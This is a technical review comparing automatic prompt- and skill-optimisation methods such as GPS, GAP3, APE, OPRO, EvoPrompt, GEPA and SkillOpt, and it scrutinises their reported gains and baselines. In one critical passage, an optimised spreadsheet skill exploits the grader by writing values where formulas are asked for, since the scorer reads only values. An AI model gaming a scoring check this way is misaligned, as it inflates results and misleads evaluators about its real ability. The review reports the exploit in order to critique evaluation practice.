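Xu and colleagues measure compute in forward passes, where one pass means running the model once on one example. Training also needs backward passes, which they count as two forward passes each. Fine-tuning and prompt tuning ran for 4,000 steps with four examples per step, so each used the equivalent of 4,000 × 4 × 3 = 48,000 forward passes. Black-box tuning used 40,000. By their count, GPS used 4,320, about one eleventh as many as fine-tuning or prompt tuning.

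The GPS figure doesn't follow from the inputs the paper lists. Six rounds of 30 prompts, with one pass for each of 32 examples and two more to write each prompt, come to 6 × 30 × 34 = 6,120 passes. That would still be about an eighth of the computation that training takes.

For an evaluator who can reach a model only through a text interface, the number of scored answers matters most. With 30 prompts and 32 examples, one round needs 960 answers and six rounds need 5,760. After the search, a GPS prompt takes about as much compute to run as a handwritten one of the same length, while full fine-tuning requires storing a separate copy of the model for each task.

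### The choice of proposer

Xu and colleagues ran GPS with back-translation, gap filling and continuation by two language models.

| Proposer | Average accuracy | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|
| None (handwritten prompts) | 57.52% | 33.52% |
| Gap filling with T5 | 57.65% | 33.83% |
| Continuation with GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) | 60.01% | 36.72% |
| Back-translation | 60.65% | 36.34% |
| Continuation with T5LM (11 billion parameters) | 61.72% | 44.29% |

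They conclude that larger language models usually write better prompts. The evidence is weak, because it comes from two models that differ in more than size. About three quarters of T5LM's lead over back-translation comes from HellaSwag. On the other nine tasks, the lead averages 0.3 points, and back-translation is ahead on two of them, WiC and one part of ANLI.

Gap filling lowered accuracy on Winogrande from 59.70% to 53.50%. The method's scoring rule, as well as its rewordings, may have hurt its results. Xu and colleagues ranked gap filling's prompts by the model's average raw scores for the answers, but ranked all the other methods' prompts by accuracy.

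Two of the best prompts show how T5LM changed the handwritten ones. For WSC, the handwritten prompt was a question about whether, "in the passage above", a pronoun refers to a certain name. T5LM removed that phrase and put "the person of" before the name, and accuracy rose from 60.58% to 70.19%. Xu and colleagues think the added words work as a hint. For COPA, T5LM changed "Select the most plausible" cause or effect to "Select the most agreeable", and accuracy rose from 93% to 96%. This gain is harder to explain, because the new wording describes the task less well. Xu and colleagues say they don't know why the prompts they found work better.

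The 61.72% in this comparison also differs from the 60.12% in the main experiment, although both are averages for GPS on the same ten tasks. Xu and colleagues don't explain the 1.60-point difference, which is larger than GPS's lead over GrIPS. GPS also looks less consistent in the main experiment, where it fell below the handwritten prompts on three tasks, than in the comparison of proposers, where the T5LM version beat them on all ten. The number of rounds may explain the difference. The paper gives six rounds as the default, but Xu and colleagues' code page keeps the prompts reported in the paper in a folder whose name indicates T5LM and a maximum of nine steps. A single lucky sample of 32 examples could also have produced the higher figure. The lower figure is the safer estimate because it averages three samples.

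### More examples and more rounds

Xu and colleagues also varied the size of the selection set from 8 to 128 examples. Larger sets generally gave larger gains, and GPS beat the handwritten prompts even with 8 examples. They kept the number of prompts per generation at 30 throughout, and note that a larger selection set might need more candidates to bring its full benefit.

They tried up to nine rounds. Average accuracy kept improving, so choosing six was a compromise to limit computation. On some tasks, including WSC and Winogrande, accuracy peaked at an early round and then fell. This decline doesn't show up in the selection score, because survivors of earlier rounds stay in the pool and the best score on the 32 examples therefore never falls. If accuracy on other questions drops as the rounds continue, the search has started to overfit those examples.

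### Choosing prompts or rewriting them

The average gain was 2.60 points, but about 59% of the total gain came from two tasks, CB (10.00 points) and HellaSwag (5.33 points). GPS did slightly worse than the handwritten prompts on Winogrande and two parts of ANLI, by 0.11 to 0.58 points. The standard deviation for HellaSwag was 5.54 points, slightly larger than the gain, so success there depended heavily on which 32 examples the search received.

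CB is also a very small test. T0's developers report their results on its validation split, which has 56 questions in the version on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, a handwritten prompt scores 78.57% on CB (44 of 56 correct) and the best reworded prompts score 83.93% (47 of 56), a difference of three correct answers.

A few bad handwritten prompts also made the CB baseline look worse. T0's developers report a mean of 70.12% over their CB prompts but a median of 78.57%, so a typical prompt scored much better than the mean. GPS's average of 80.12% is only slightly above that median. Across the ten tasks, the handwritten prompts' medians average 59.3%, and GPS's average is below the median on five tasks. This comparison is somewhat unfair to GPS, whose own medians might be higher than its averages, but it shows that part of the gain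 came from removing bad prompts.

The main experiment can't measure the size of that part because it compares the average of *K* searched prompts with the average of *K* handwritten ones. GPS may return several close copies of one good seed, and their average would beat the average of all the seeds even if rewording had improved nothing. This can happen even though *K* equals the number of seeds. The experiment lacks a baseline that scores the handwritten prompts on the same 32 examples and uses only the best.

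The nearest substitute is the method in *Zero-Label Prompt Selection* (Liao, Zheng and Yang, 2022), which shares an author, Yang, with GPS and uses the same task model and handwritten prompts. The method picks one handwritten prompt for each task without using labels. It runs every prompt on unlabelled questions and discards the prompts with which the model is least confident, meaning that its two most likely answers have similar probabilities. For each question, it averages each answer's log probability across the remaining prompts and uses the answer with the highest average as a provisional label. It then chooses the prompt whose answers match these labels most often.

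| Task | Handwritten prompts, average | GPS, main experiment | GPS with T5LM, comparison of proposers | One handwritten prompt, chosen without labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI R1 | 43.16 | 44.06 | 46.47 | 45.10 |
| ANLI R2 | 38.68 | 38.10 | 39.91 | 40.50 |
| ANLI R3 | 41.87 | 41.51 | 43.01 | 42.92 |
| CB | 70.12 | 80.12 | 80.00 | 80.36 |
| RTE | 80.97 | 84.22 | 83.86 | 86.28 |
| WSC | 61.06 | 63.62 | 65.48 | 62.50 |
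| Winogrande | 59.70 | 59.59 | 61.96 | 60.54 |
| COPA | 90.02 | 93.50 | 93.43 | 92.00 |
| HellaSwag | 33.52 | 38.85 | 44.29 | 34.33 |
| WiC | 56.13 | 57.65 | 58.82 | 58.78 |
| Average | 57.52 | 60.12 | 61.72 | 60.33 |

Choosing a handwritten prompt therefore did as well as the main GPS result on average, and better on seven of the ten tasks. It reproduced the whole gain on CB. On RTE, the chosen prompt scored 86.28% and another handwritten prompt only 75.81%, so the choice mattered a lot. The comparison is uneven, because Liao and colleagues could use many unlabelled questions and their result is for one prompt, while the GPS result is an average that includes its weaker surviving prompts.

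HellaSwag is the exception. Choosing prompts raised accuracy there by less than one point, while GPS with T5LM raised it by more than ten. HellaSwag also accounts for 72% of the T5LM version's lead over the chosen prompts, so the best evidence that rewriting improved accuracy beyond what choosing achieved comes mainly from one task.

Even on HellaSwag, the search missed a much better prompt. T0's developers had raised the median accuracy from 33.65% to 57.93% by removing the instruction, so that the model just continued the text. That accuracy is higher than both GPS results and the full fine-tuning result in Xu and colleagues' experiment. How much of the model's ability a search finds depends on the proposer, and one that rewords instructions is unlikely to suggest having none.

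Rewording prompts can also lower accuracy considerably when nobody selects among the results. To test their method, Liao and colleagues replaced some of the handwritten prompts with the lowest-scoring prompts that a version of GPS had produced. Average accuracy over all the prompts was 59.95% with 10% replaced and 50.93% with 80% replaced.

### GAP3: a search without seed prompts

GPS needs several good handwritten prompts and a separate model to reword them. *Genetic Prompt Search via Exploiting Language Model Probabilities* (Zhao, Wang and Yang, 2023) describes GAP3, a genetic search that needs no handwritten instruction. The user specifies the permitted answers and the places where prompt text may go, for example before and after a film review. These places start empty, and the search fills them one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

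The standard version keeps a population of 64 prompts for 50 rounds. In each round it does the following:

1. Score all 64 prompts on the labelled examples and keep the best eight. If the best prompt from earlier rounds beats them all, it takes the last of these places.
2. Draw pairs from the eight, favouring those with higher scores. For each place in the template, exchange the two prompts' text with a probability of 50%.
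3. Change each new prompt with a probability of 75%, by inserting a token at a random position or replacing an existing one.
4. Continue until there are 64 new prompts.

The exchange in step 2 is called crossover. Genetic algorithms usually include it, but GPS doesn't. It isn't clear how much combining prompts helps. GAP3's accuracy varied with the probability of an exchange, and Zhao and colleagues had no rule for setting it. A later method called GEPA can merge two candidates that share an ancestor, but *When Does GEPA Merge Help?* (2026) notes that when to merge was still an open question.

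To choose a new token, GAP3 leaves a gap in the prompt and asks a model that predicts missing words, such as RoBERTa, what belongs there. It asks twice for each labelled example, once with the correct answer visible and once with it hidden. For each possible token *t*, it then calculates:

log *P*(*t* | answer visible) − log *P*(*t* | answer hidden)

By Bayes' rule, if showing the model the correct answer makes a token more probable, then putting that token in the prompt makes the correct answer more probable. GAP3 adds up the differences over all examples and inserts the token with the highest total, unless this would repeat an earlier prompt. Language models don't follow Bayes' rule exactly, so GAP3 also checks how much the inserted token helped. If the estimate was too high, it subtracts the largest error so far from that token's later estimates.

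When two prompts get the same number of examples right, GAP3 picks the one that leads the model to assign higher probabilities to its correct answers. Wrong answers count as zero. When Zhao and colleagues removed that last rule, accuracy fell by 1.0 point on one task and 0.5 on another.

They tested GAP3 on seven tasks with 16 labelled examples for each possible answer. With RoBERTa as the task model, GAP3 averaged 74.4%, compared with 71.5% for black-box tuning, 69.2% for prompt tuning and 65.8% for handwritten prompts. Full fine-tuning averaged 84.1%. With GPT-2 large as the task model, GAP3 averaged 71.2% and handwritten prompts 54.8%. GPT-2 can't fill gaps, so RoBERTa supplied the tokens in that experiment. Replacing RoBERTa with a smaller BERT model lowered GAP3's average only to 70.5%.

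As with GPS, one task accounts for much of the improvement. On DBPedia, where the model sorts texts into 14 categories, GAP3 raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 41.3% to 83.7%, about 70% of the total gain across the seven tasks. On MRPC, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, the handwritten prompt scored 10 points higher than GAP3. On RTE, no gradient-free method used with RoBERTa did notably better than guessing.

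Zhao and colleagues also reran GPS, but only on the four tasks for which they had several handwritten prompts, so its published average isn't comparable with GAP3's average over seven. The averages on the four shared tasks are:

| Task model | Best handwritten prompts | GPS | GAP3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa large | 64.9% | 63.3% | 69.3% |
| GPT-2 large | 58.7% | 63.6% | 66.8% |

With RoBERTa, GPS did worse than the best handwritten prompts, though it beat them with the other model. This baseline favors the handwritten prompts, because Zhao and colleagues tried all the available ones and reported the best score. Still, it is close to the comparison missing from the original experiment. GAP3 had the advantage of a much longer search, scoring 3,200 prompts in each run while GPS scored 250. Zhao and colleagues regard the two methods' resources as roughly comparable, partly because GPS relied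 on a far larger model to write its prompts.

GAP3's accuracy kept rising as the number of examples per answer grew from 16 to 128, with no sign of levelling off. But each labelled example requires about 8,000 model calls, so large selection sets take a lot of computation. The search also needs word probabilities, which an interface that returns only text doesn't provide. Like AutoPrompt's triggers, GAP3's prompts are mostly unreadable, apart from an occasional keyword.

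## Having a language model write and revise the prompts

In GPS, the proposer received a prompt and returned a rewording, without being told how well the prompt had worked. Given more to work with, a capable language model can infer an instruction from solved examples, combine two prompts into one, or read the record of a failed attempt and write a rule to prevent the same mistake. The methods below differ mainly in what they give the proposer. APE, OPRO, EvoPrompt and Promptbreeder date from 2022 and 2023. The models they used are long out of date, so their results are now of historical interest, but later methods still build on their loops.

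### Solved examples: APE

*Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022) introduced Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), which needs no seed prompt. The proposer model receives five inputs with their correct outputs and must write the instruction that connects them. Given the pairs "hot, cold" and "tall, short", for example, it might propose "Write the opposite of the word."

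The program collects many proposed prompts and scores them in stages to save model calls. It first tries every prompt on a small batch of labelled examples and drops the weakest. It then tests the rest on a fresh batch, updates their average scores, and drops the weakest again, repeating this until only a few are left to run on the whole training set. The score is either accuracy or the log probability that the task model assigns to the correct answer.

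Zhou and colleagues also tried further rounds in which the proposer wrote variants of the best instructions. The candidates improved on average, but the top one usually stayed the same, so by default APE generates candidates only once and then selects from them.

On 24 short language tasks with InstructGPT, APE's instructions had an interquartile mean accuracy (the mean of the middle half of the scores) of 0.810, compared with 0.749 for instructions written by people. They matched or beat the human instructions on every task. A version that took the model's proposal without searching did worse than APE on all 24, so much of the benefit came from generating many instructions and testing them. The chosen instructions were also suited to the prompt format used in the search. On three tasks, adding solved examples to an instruction that APE had selected without them made the results worse.

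### Past prompts and their scores: OPRO

*Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced OPRO (Optimization by PROmpting), which gives the proposer the scores of earlier prompts, information that APE's proposer does not receive. The proposer's input lists earlier prompts with their accuracy on a small training set, from lowest to highest. It also contains a few solved examples and a request for a new instruction with a higher score. Each step produces up to eight instructions, which the program scores and adds to the list. The search ends at a step limit or when the proposer stops finding improvements.

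This works only if a language model can use a trend in a list of scores. Yang, Wang and colleagues first tested this by having models fit a line to points, where each guess was a pair of numbers. When the error fell as the guesses went from (8, 7) to (8, 6) to (8, 5), GPT-4 tended to try (8, 4) next. But none of the three models they tried found the shortest route through 50 cities in any of five problems.

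The best-known result is for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with Google's PaLM 2-L as the task model. PaLM 2-L solved 34.0% of the problems with no instruction, 71.8% with "Let's think step by step" and 80.2% with OPRO's "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." An APE prompt that also asked for step-by-step work scored only 58.8%, so asking for step-by-step work doesn't explain the differences. The more capable proposer didn't always do better either, since GPT-4's best instruction scored 74.5% and GPT-3.5's scored 78.5%.

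A developer may have only a score for each prompt, such as the share of users who finish a task. *Embedding by Elicitation* (Lin, Letham and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for such cases called ReElicit. The proposer looks at past prompts and their scores and names a few features that seem to matter, such as how strictly a prompt controls the answer format. Then, without seeing the scores, it rates every prompt from 0 to 1 on each feature. A statistical model estimates how the score depends on the features and picks a promising combination of ratings, and the proposer writes a prompt to match it.

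Lin and colleagues compared ReElicit with versions of APE, OPRO, Promptbreeder and a method called TextGrad on ten tasks, allowing each method 30 prompts per run and repeating every run 30 times. ReElicit had the best overall results. The comparison somewhat favoured it, because the other methods worked without the examples or written feedback that some of them normally use, and ReElicit's additional calls to the proposer didn't count towards the 30-prompt limit.

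### Two parent prompts: EvoPrompt and Promptbreeder

*EvoPrompt* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) also uses genetic search, but has a language model perform the crossover and mutation. GAP3 swaps pieces of text between prompts without regard to grammar, whereas a language model can combine two instructions into a sentence that still makes sense. EvoPrompt starts with a population of handwritten and model-generated prompts. The handwritten example below uses the task from the earlier sections.

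| Step | Prompt |
|---|---|
| First parent | {premise} Are we justified in saying that "{hypothesis}"? Yes, no, or maybe? |
| Second parent | {premise} Using only the text above, decide whether "{hypothesis}" is true. Yes, no, or maybe? |
| After crossover | {premise} Using only the text above, are we justified in saying that "{hypothesis}"? Yes, no, or maybe? |
| After mutation | {premise} Going by this passage alone, can we conclude that "{hypothesis}"? Yes, no, or maybe? |

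The program draws parents at random, with probability proportional to their scores on the selection set. This favors higher-scoring prompts only mildly, since a prompt with 80% accuracy is only a third more likely to become a parent than one with 60%. Each round, a population of *N* prompts produces *N* new ones, and the program keeps the best *N* of the 2*N*.

A second version borrows from differential evolution, an algorithm that moves a solution by the difference between two others. The proposer compares two prompts and changes only the parts where they differ, on the assumption that wording shared by surviving prompts is probably useful. It combines the changed parts with the best prompt so far, then crosses the result with an existing prompt. The new prompt replaces the existing one if it scores higher.

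With GPT-3.5 as the proposer and Alpaca-7b, a small open model, as the task model, the genetic version averaged 76.25% on seven classification tasks, the differential version 77.05%, and APE 73.80%. Guo and colleagues report an average of 71.07% for handwritten instructions, although the seven scores they list average 69.67%. About three quarters of the differential version's gain over those seven scores came from two tasks. One was telling subjective sentences from objective ones, where the handwritten instruction did no better than guessing (49.75%) and the new prompt reached 75.55%. On the three tasks of judging whether a review is positive or negative, the handwritten instructions already scored about 90%, and the gain was at most 1.5 points.

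The instruction that tells the proposer how to change a prompt is itself a prompt, so a search can vary it too. *Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2023) does this. Each member of the population contains two task prompts, which the task model uses one after the other, and a mutation prompt, such as one that begins "Say that instruction again in another way". The program draws two members, compares their accuracy on 100 random training examples, and replaces the less accurate member with a copy of the other, changed in one of nine ways picked at random. Some of these changes rewrite a task prompt, some use several parents or start again from the task description, and others rewrite the mutation prompt.

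With PaLM 2-L, Promptbreeder reached 83.9% on GSM8K zero-shot, slightly above OPRO's 80.2%, though it had the advantage of using two prompts per question. Fernando and colleagues attribute the result to the prompt "SOLUTION", which few people would pick as the best by reading it. Another prompt that evolved for GSM8K resembles a teacher's instructions, with requests for neat working and full sentences.

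### Failures and transcripts: GEPA

A score can show the proposer that a prompt did badly, but not why. In 2023, a method called APO already gave the proposer examples that the task model had answered wrongly. When Guo and colleagues reran APO on the subjectivity task, it scored 70.55%, the same as their genetic version. In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) give the proposer the whole transcript, including the task model's reasoning, its tool use and any comments from the scoring program.

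GEPA (Genetic-Pareto) can improve systems in which a model works in several steps with a separate prompt for each. It changes one of these prompts at a time, in rotation. The labelled data outside the held-out set forms two groups, a training set for learning from mistakes and a selection set for scoring. A rollout is one complete run of the system on one example. The search goes as follows:

1. Score the seed prompt on the whole selection set and put it in the pool.
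2. Choose a parent from the pool, by a rule explained below.
3. Run the parent on three training examples and save the transcripts, scores and feedback.
4. Give these to the proposer with the current prompt, and ask it to work out what went wrong and write a better instruction.
5. Run the new prompt on the same three examples. If the score hasn't risen, discard the prompt.
6. If the score has risen, test the new prompt on the whole selection set and add it to the pool.
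7. Go back to step 2 until the budget runs out, then return the prompt with the highest average on the selection set.

The three-example test takes few rollouts but is unreliable. If the model had an even chance of getting each example right whatever the prompt, a useless revision would still outscore its parent 34% of the time. The test's purpose is to avoid fully scoring most bad revisions. With a selection set of 300 examples, a revision that fails the test takes 6 rollouts and one that passes takes 306, so the 6,871 rollouts GEPA used on one task would cover at most 21 passing revisions.

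The feedback often includes more than a score. On two tasks that involve searching Wikipedia, it lists the documents the system should have found but didn't. On an instruction-following test, it lists which requirements the answer met and which it missed.

#### Why GEPA keeps a prompt with a lower average

GEPA chooses a parent by comparing prompts on each selection example separately, rather than taking the prompt with the best average. It lists every prompt that has the top score on at least one example, then removes any prompt if another does better on at least one example and at least as well on all the others. The remaining prompts form the Pareto front. In this invented example, 1 is a correct answer and 0 is a wrong one.

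| Prompt | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 | Example 4 | Example 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 40% |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 80% |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 40% |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 60% |

B solves every example that A or D solves, and more, so A and D can no longer be parents. C stays, although its average is 20 points below D's, because only C solves example 5. The program picks the next parent at random, with each remaining prompt's chance proportional to the number of examples on which it has the top score. B has the top score on four examples and C on two, so B has a two-thirds chance and C one third. C's wording probably contains something useful that B's lacks, and a revision of C might add what B already does well. A search that revised only B could find such a prompt only if the proposer came up with the missing idea again.

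During a replication on two reasoning models, Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026) reconstructed a run in which one mathematics prompt with an average of 0.912 stayed available as a parent, although another averaged 0.9185 (*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*).

Agrawal and colleagues tested the rule on four tasks with Qwen3 8B, a small open model. With the rule, GEPA gained an average of 12.44 points over the seed prompts. It gained 6.05 points when it instead always revised the best prompt, and 5.11 when it kept the best four. When answers vary between runs, the rule can keep a poor prompt on the front because of one lucky answer to a hard example.

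### Results against reinforcement learning and MIPROv2

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with the leading prompt search method of the time and with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. In GRPO, the model attempts each question several times, here 12, and training adjusts the weights to make the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely. Training ran for 500 steps with four questions each, so it took 500 × 4 × 12 = 24,000 attempts, or rollouts.

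The prompt search MIPROv2 chooses instructions and solved examples together. To make the solved examples, it runs the system on training questions and keeps the runs that succeed. In this experiment it prepared 18 instructions and 18 sets of solved examples for each prompt in the system. It then uses a Bayesian search to look for the best combination. A statistical model estimates which combinations are likely to score well, the program tries one, and the result updates the estimates. MIPROv2 writes its instructions before this search and doesn't revise them in response to particular mistakes. *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (2024), which introduced the original version, MIPRO, found that on most tasks choosing solved examples helped more than choosing instructions, and that doing both was generally best.

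The table gives scores on held-out examples with Qwen3 8B. Answering HotpotQA questions requires information from several Wikipedia articles, and HoVer measures whether the system finds all the articles needed to check a claim. IFBench tests whether the system follows precise output rules. In PUPA, the system has to get help from an outside model without revealing personal information. AIME-2025 and LiveBench-Math are mathematics tests.

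| Task | Seed prompts | GRPO | MIPROv2 | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.33 | 43.33 | 55.33 | 62.33 |
| HoVer | 35.33 | 38.67 | 47.33 | 52.33 |
| IFBench | 36.90 | 35.88 | 36.22 | 38.61 |
| PUPA | 80.82 | 86.66 | 81.55 | 91.85 |
| AIME-2025 | 27.33 | 38.00 | 20.00 | 32.00 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.70 | 51.26 | 46.60 | 51.95 |
| Average | 45.23 | 48.91 | 47.84 | 54.85 |

GEPA beat GRPO on five of the six tasks and by about 6 points on average, but HotpotQA and HoVer account for 93% of its total lead. On these two tasks, GEPA's feedback listed the missing documents, while GRPO learned only from a numerical score. On the two mathematics tests, GEPA was 0.7 points ahead on one and 6 behind on the other. The result supports prompt search most clearly where written feedback can explain a mistake. Most of the GRPO runs trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, but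 the gap was similar in a run that trained all the weights on a version of HoVer.

Agrawal and colleagues say that GEPA used up to 35 times fewer rollouts than GRPO. That figure comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts but kept searching until 3,593. Over whole runs, GEPA used between 3.4 and 13 times fewer rollouts than GRPO, depending on the task. GEPA used most of its rollouts to score prompts, and needed only 79 to 737 training rollouts to find its best prompts.

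With OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini as the task model, GEPA raised the average over the same tasks from 53.03% to 65.22%, while MIPROv2 raised it to 58.67% with a nearly equal search budget. Without solved examples, MIPROv2 averaged 57.14%, so the examples added only 1.5 points. GEPA did better using instructions alone, and Agrawal and colleagues suggest that newer models have become better at following instructions and analysing their own mistakes.

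TextGrad, which also revises prompts in response to written criticism, averaged 59.14% in this experiment. It received the same kind of feedback as GEPA, though not separately for each step, so the feedback alone can't explain GEPA's lead. Merging prompts from different branches of the search, an optional step in GEPA, raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by another 1.1 points but lowered Qwen3 8B's by 2.5.

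### SkillOpt and other methods of 2026

Many recent searches improve a skill, a document of procedures that an agent loads before it starts work. In *SkillOpt*, Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026) revise this document in small steps, much as training adjusts a model's weights, and test each change.

In each step, the task model attempts a batch of training tasks, 40 by default. The proposer reads the transcripts in groups of eight, keeping failures and successes separate, and suggests passages to add, delete or replace. It then merges and ranks the suggestions, and the program applies at most four of them, a limit that falls to two later in the run. The revised skill replaces the current one only if it scores strictly higher on the selection set. If it doesn't, the program records the failed edits and the drop in score for the proposer, to help it avoid repeating them. After the second and each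 later full pass through the training tasks, the proposer also compares results on the same 20 tasks under the old and new skills and writes longer-term advice into a protected part of the document.

Yang, Gong and colleagues tested SkillOpt on six benchmarks with seven task models, and tested one of these models, GPT-5.5, inside two coding agents as well. In all 52 combinations it came first or tied for first. These are GPT-5.5's average held-out scores over the six benchmarks without a coding agent:

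| Source of the prompt or skill | Average score |
|---|---|
| No skill | 58.8% |
| One attempt by GPT-5.5, never revised | 66.5% |
| GEPA | 73.4% |
| Human expert | 73.7% |
| SkillOpt | 82.3% |

The expert's document alone achieved almost two thirds of SkillOpt's 23.5-point gain, and on average it did as well as GEPA.

SkillOpt's published scores may also be slightly too high. When Yang, Gong and colleagues varied the settings on three of the benchmarks, the default settings scored 87.1%, 77.5% and 61.3% on held-out data. The main results for these benchmarks are 87.3%, 80.7% and 66.9%, which match the best held-out scores from three series of runs that changed the edit limit or its schedule. If they chose the settings by those scores, they used the held-out data in the search. With the default scores, SkillOpt's six-benchmark average would be 1.5 points lower but still the highest.

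The effect of individual parts depended on the task. Without the record of failed edits, scores fell by 1.6 to 4.6 points. Removing both the longer-term advice and the proposer's notes to itself lowered the spreadsheet score from 77.5% to 55.0%, but lowered the other two scores by less than 2 points.

SkillOpt had become a standard comparison by late 2026. *SKILL.PNG* (November 2026) compares its own method with SkillOpt, run with GPT-6 Luna as the proposer, and with skills that GPT-5.5 writes in one pass from a task description and five examples. Its method replaces the text with an image that training methods adjust through the frozen model. In some cases the optimisation found nothing that scored better on the selection data than using no skill.

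*Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* (2026) describes several related methods. SkillAdam changes the size of its edits as it goes, EvoSkill keeps skills that raise the success rate on held-out data, and Trace2Skill extracts lessons from transcripts. Others include cost in the goal, for example by penalising long prompts, although a shortened skill can cost more to use.

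### Data, model calls and readability

The methods report their costs in different units, so the table is only a rough guide.

| Method | Labelled examples used in the search | Size of the search | Final prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| APE | five for each proposal, plus a scoring set | one set of candidates, with weak ones dropped early | a short instruction |
| OPRO | a small training set | up to 8 prompts per step | a short instruction |
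| EvoPrompt | a selection set | *N* new prompts per round | a readable instruction |
| Promptbreeder | 100 for each score, from a larger set | repeated contests between two members | sometimes readable, sometimes odd |
| ReElicit | 250 or 500 | 30 prompts, or 7,500 to 15,000 answers | a readable instruction |
| MIPROv2 | 90 to 450 | 2,270 to 6,926 rollouts | an instruction with solved examples |
| GEPA | 90 to 450 | 1,839 to 7,051 rollouts | a long, detailed instruction |
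| SkillOpt | 179 on one benchmark | 21 to 214 million tokens | a document of 379 to 1,995 tokens |

One rollout can take several model calls. In HoVer, for example, the system writes two search queries and two summaries for each claim. The proposer makes further calls. The total cost can still be small. Running GEPA on all six tasks with GPT-4.1 Mini cost $86, and running MIPROv2 cost $76.

Methods that learn from transcripts can work with little training data if the mistakes have a common cause. When Yang, Gong and colleagues gave SkillOpt a single training example, GPT-5.5 scored 59.1% on a test of advanced mathematics, compared with 70.5% with the full training set. On spreadsheets, it scored 47.5% with one example and 78.0% with the full set. Both single-example searches still had a full selection set, so they used many more than one labelled example.

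GEPA's prompts are much longer than a typical seed but up to 9.2 times shorter than MIPROv2's, which include whole solved examples. Its instructions also make sense to a reader. For the second search in HotpotQA, the seed prompt did little more than name the fields to read and write. The final prompt explains that the first search usually covers only part of the question, that the second should look for related articles still missing, and that rewording the question is useless. SkillOpt's skills are just as readable, and each of the six that Yang, Gong and colleagues examined came from only one to four accepted revisions. A reader can therefore see what changed, but when a revision contains several edits, the score doesn't show which of them helped.

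### Knowledge written into the prompt

When an evaluator uses these methods to measure a model, a higher score may partly reflect what the proposer added to the prompt. A proposer that receives questions, answers and feedback can include information from them, and one that is stronger than the task model can also include its own knowledge.

GEPA has the proposer pick out specialised facts from the examples and write them into the new prompt, because the task model may not have them later. The HotpotQA prompt contains a sample search query about the population of Madeira in 2011, which probably comes from a training question. In another experiment, GPT-4o wrote programs for an AMD chip, and GEPA's feedback included passages from technical manuals. The programs' average use of the chip's vector-processing capacity rose from 4.25% to 26.85% when GPT-4o was given a single GEPA prompt and no access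 to the manuals, so the prompt probably supplied information that the model lacked or hadn't applied.

A prompt can also include information about how answers are scored. One of SkillOpt's spreadsheet rules is to write calculated values into the cells even when the task mentions formulas, because the scoring program reads only values. This rule may raise the score a lot without making the model any better at spreadsheets.

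Testing on held-out questions gives some protection, since copying the answer to a training question into the prompt doesn't help with a different question. For IFBench, Agrawal and colleagues went further and tested on types of output rule that weren't in the training data, and GEPA gained only 1.7 points with Qwen3 8B. But facts and scoring rules that apply to the whole task will help on held-out questions too.

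Using the task model as its own proposer prevents a stronger model from adding its knowledge to the prompt. In four comparisons with two smaller GPT-5.4 models, SkillOpt kept 56% to 74% of its gain when the task model replaced GPT-5.5 as the proposer. The lost gain may have come from knowledge that GPT-5.5 added, or the smaller models may be worse at diagnosing mistakes. The task model still learns from the labelled answers and the feedback, so the remaining gain could come from information in those.

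Both papers also test finished prompts in other settings. Prompts that GEPA developed entirely with Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9.00 points, more than MIPROv2 gained by optimizing prompts on GPT-4.1 Mini directly. A spreadsheet skill developed in one coding agent, Codex, raised GPT-5.5's score in another, Claude Code, from 22.1% to 81.8%. These tests show that a prompt can help models or agents other than the one it was developed with. The gains could still come from facts about a particular task, which would be as useful to a second model as to the first, so moving a skill to a different benchmark is a stricter test. A skill developed on one set of olympiad problems improved results on another set by 3.7 points for GPT-5.4 and by 1.8 and 1.3 points for its two smaller versions.

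The remaining checks are on the text of the prompts. SkillOpt's instructions to the proposer rule out values from particular tasks. Yang, Gong and colleagues print one rule from each of six skills, and none of these rules names a specific question, file or entity. Agrawal and colleagues publish complete prompts and observe that these often contain detailed instructions, whereas earlier searches gained mainly from text resembling solved examples. Reading a prompt can reveal a copied answer, but not how much a general-looking rule contributes. Deleting the facts and scoring hints from a finished prompt and measuring its held-out score again would be a more direct check.

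## Choosing among prompts with few labelled examples

All these searches rank candidates by their scores on a selection set, which is often small. GPS used 32 examples, and GEPA can discard a revision after testing it on three. A score from so few examples is a rough estimate of a prompt's accuracy on other questions of the same kind, so the worse of two prompts can easily score higher.

*More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) describes a system that checks whether claims have support. Two optimised versions of its prompts each got 16 of 24 development examples right, but on 120 held-out examples one version got ten more right than the other, a difference of 8.34 points.

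### The standard error of one score

Suppose a prompt has a true accuracy of *p*. Each example adds 1 to its total with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, so a single result has variance *p*(1 − *p*). The average of *n* independent results has variance *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, and the standard error is the square root of that:

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

If a prompt's true accuracy is 60%, its measured accuracy on 32 examples has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4/32) = 0.087, or 8.7 percentage points. About 95% of measured scores fall within two standard errors of the true value, so this prompt could easily score anywhere from 43% to 77%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many examples.

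### Comparing prompts on the same examples

If two prompts with 60% accuracy are tested on different sets of 32 examples, each score has a standard error of 8.7 points, and the difference between the scores has a standard error of √2 × 8.7 = 12.2 points. Some of that error arises because one set may be harder than the other. Testing both prompts on the same examples removes this source of error, and the difference then depends only on the examples that one prompt gets right and the other gets wrong.

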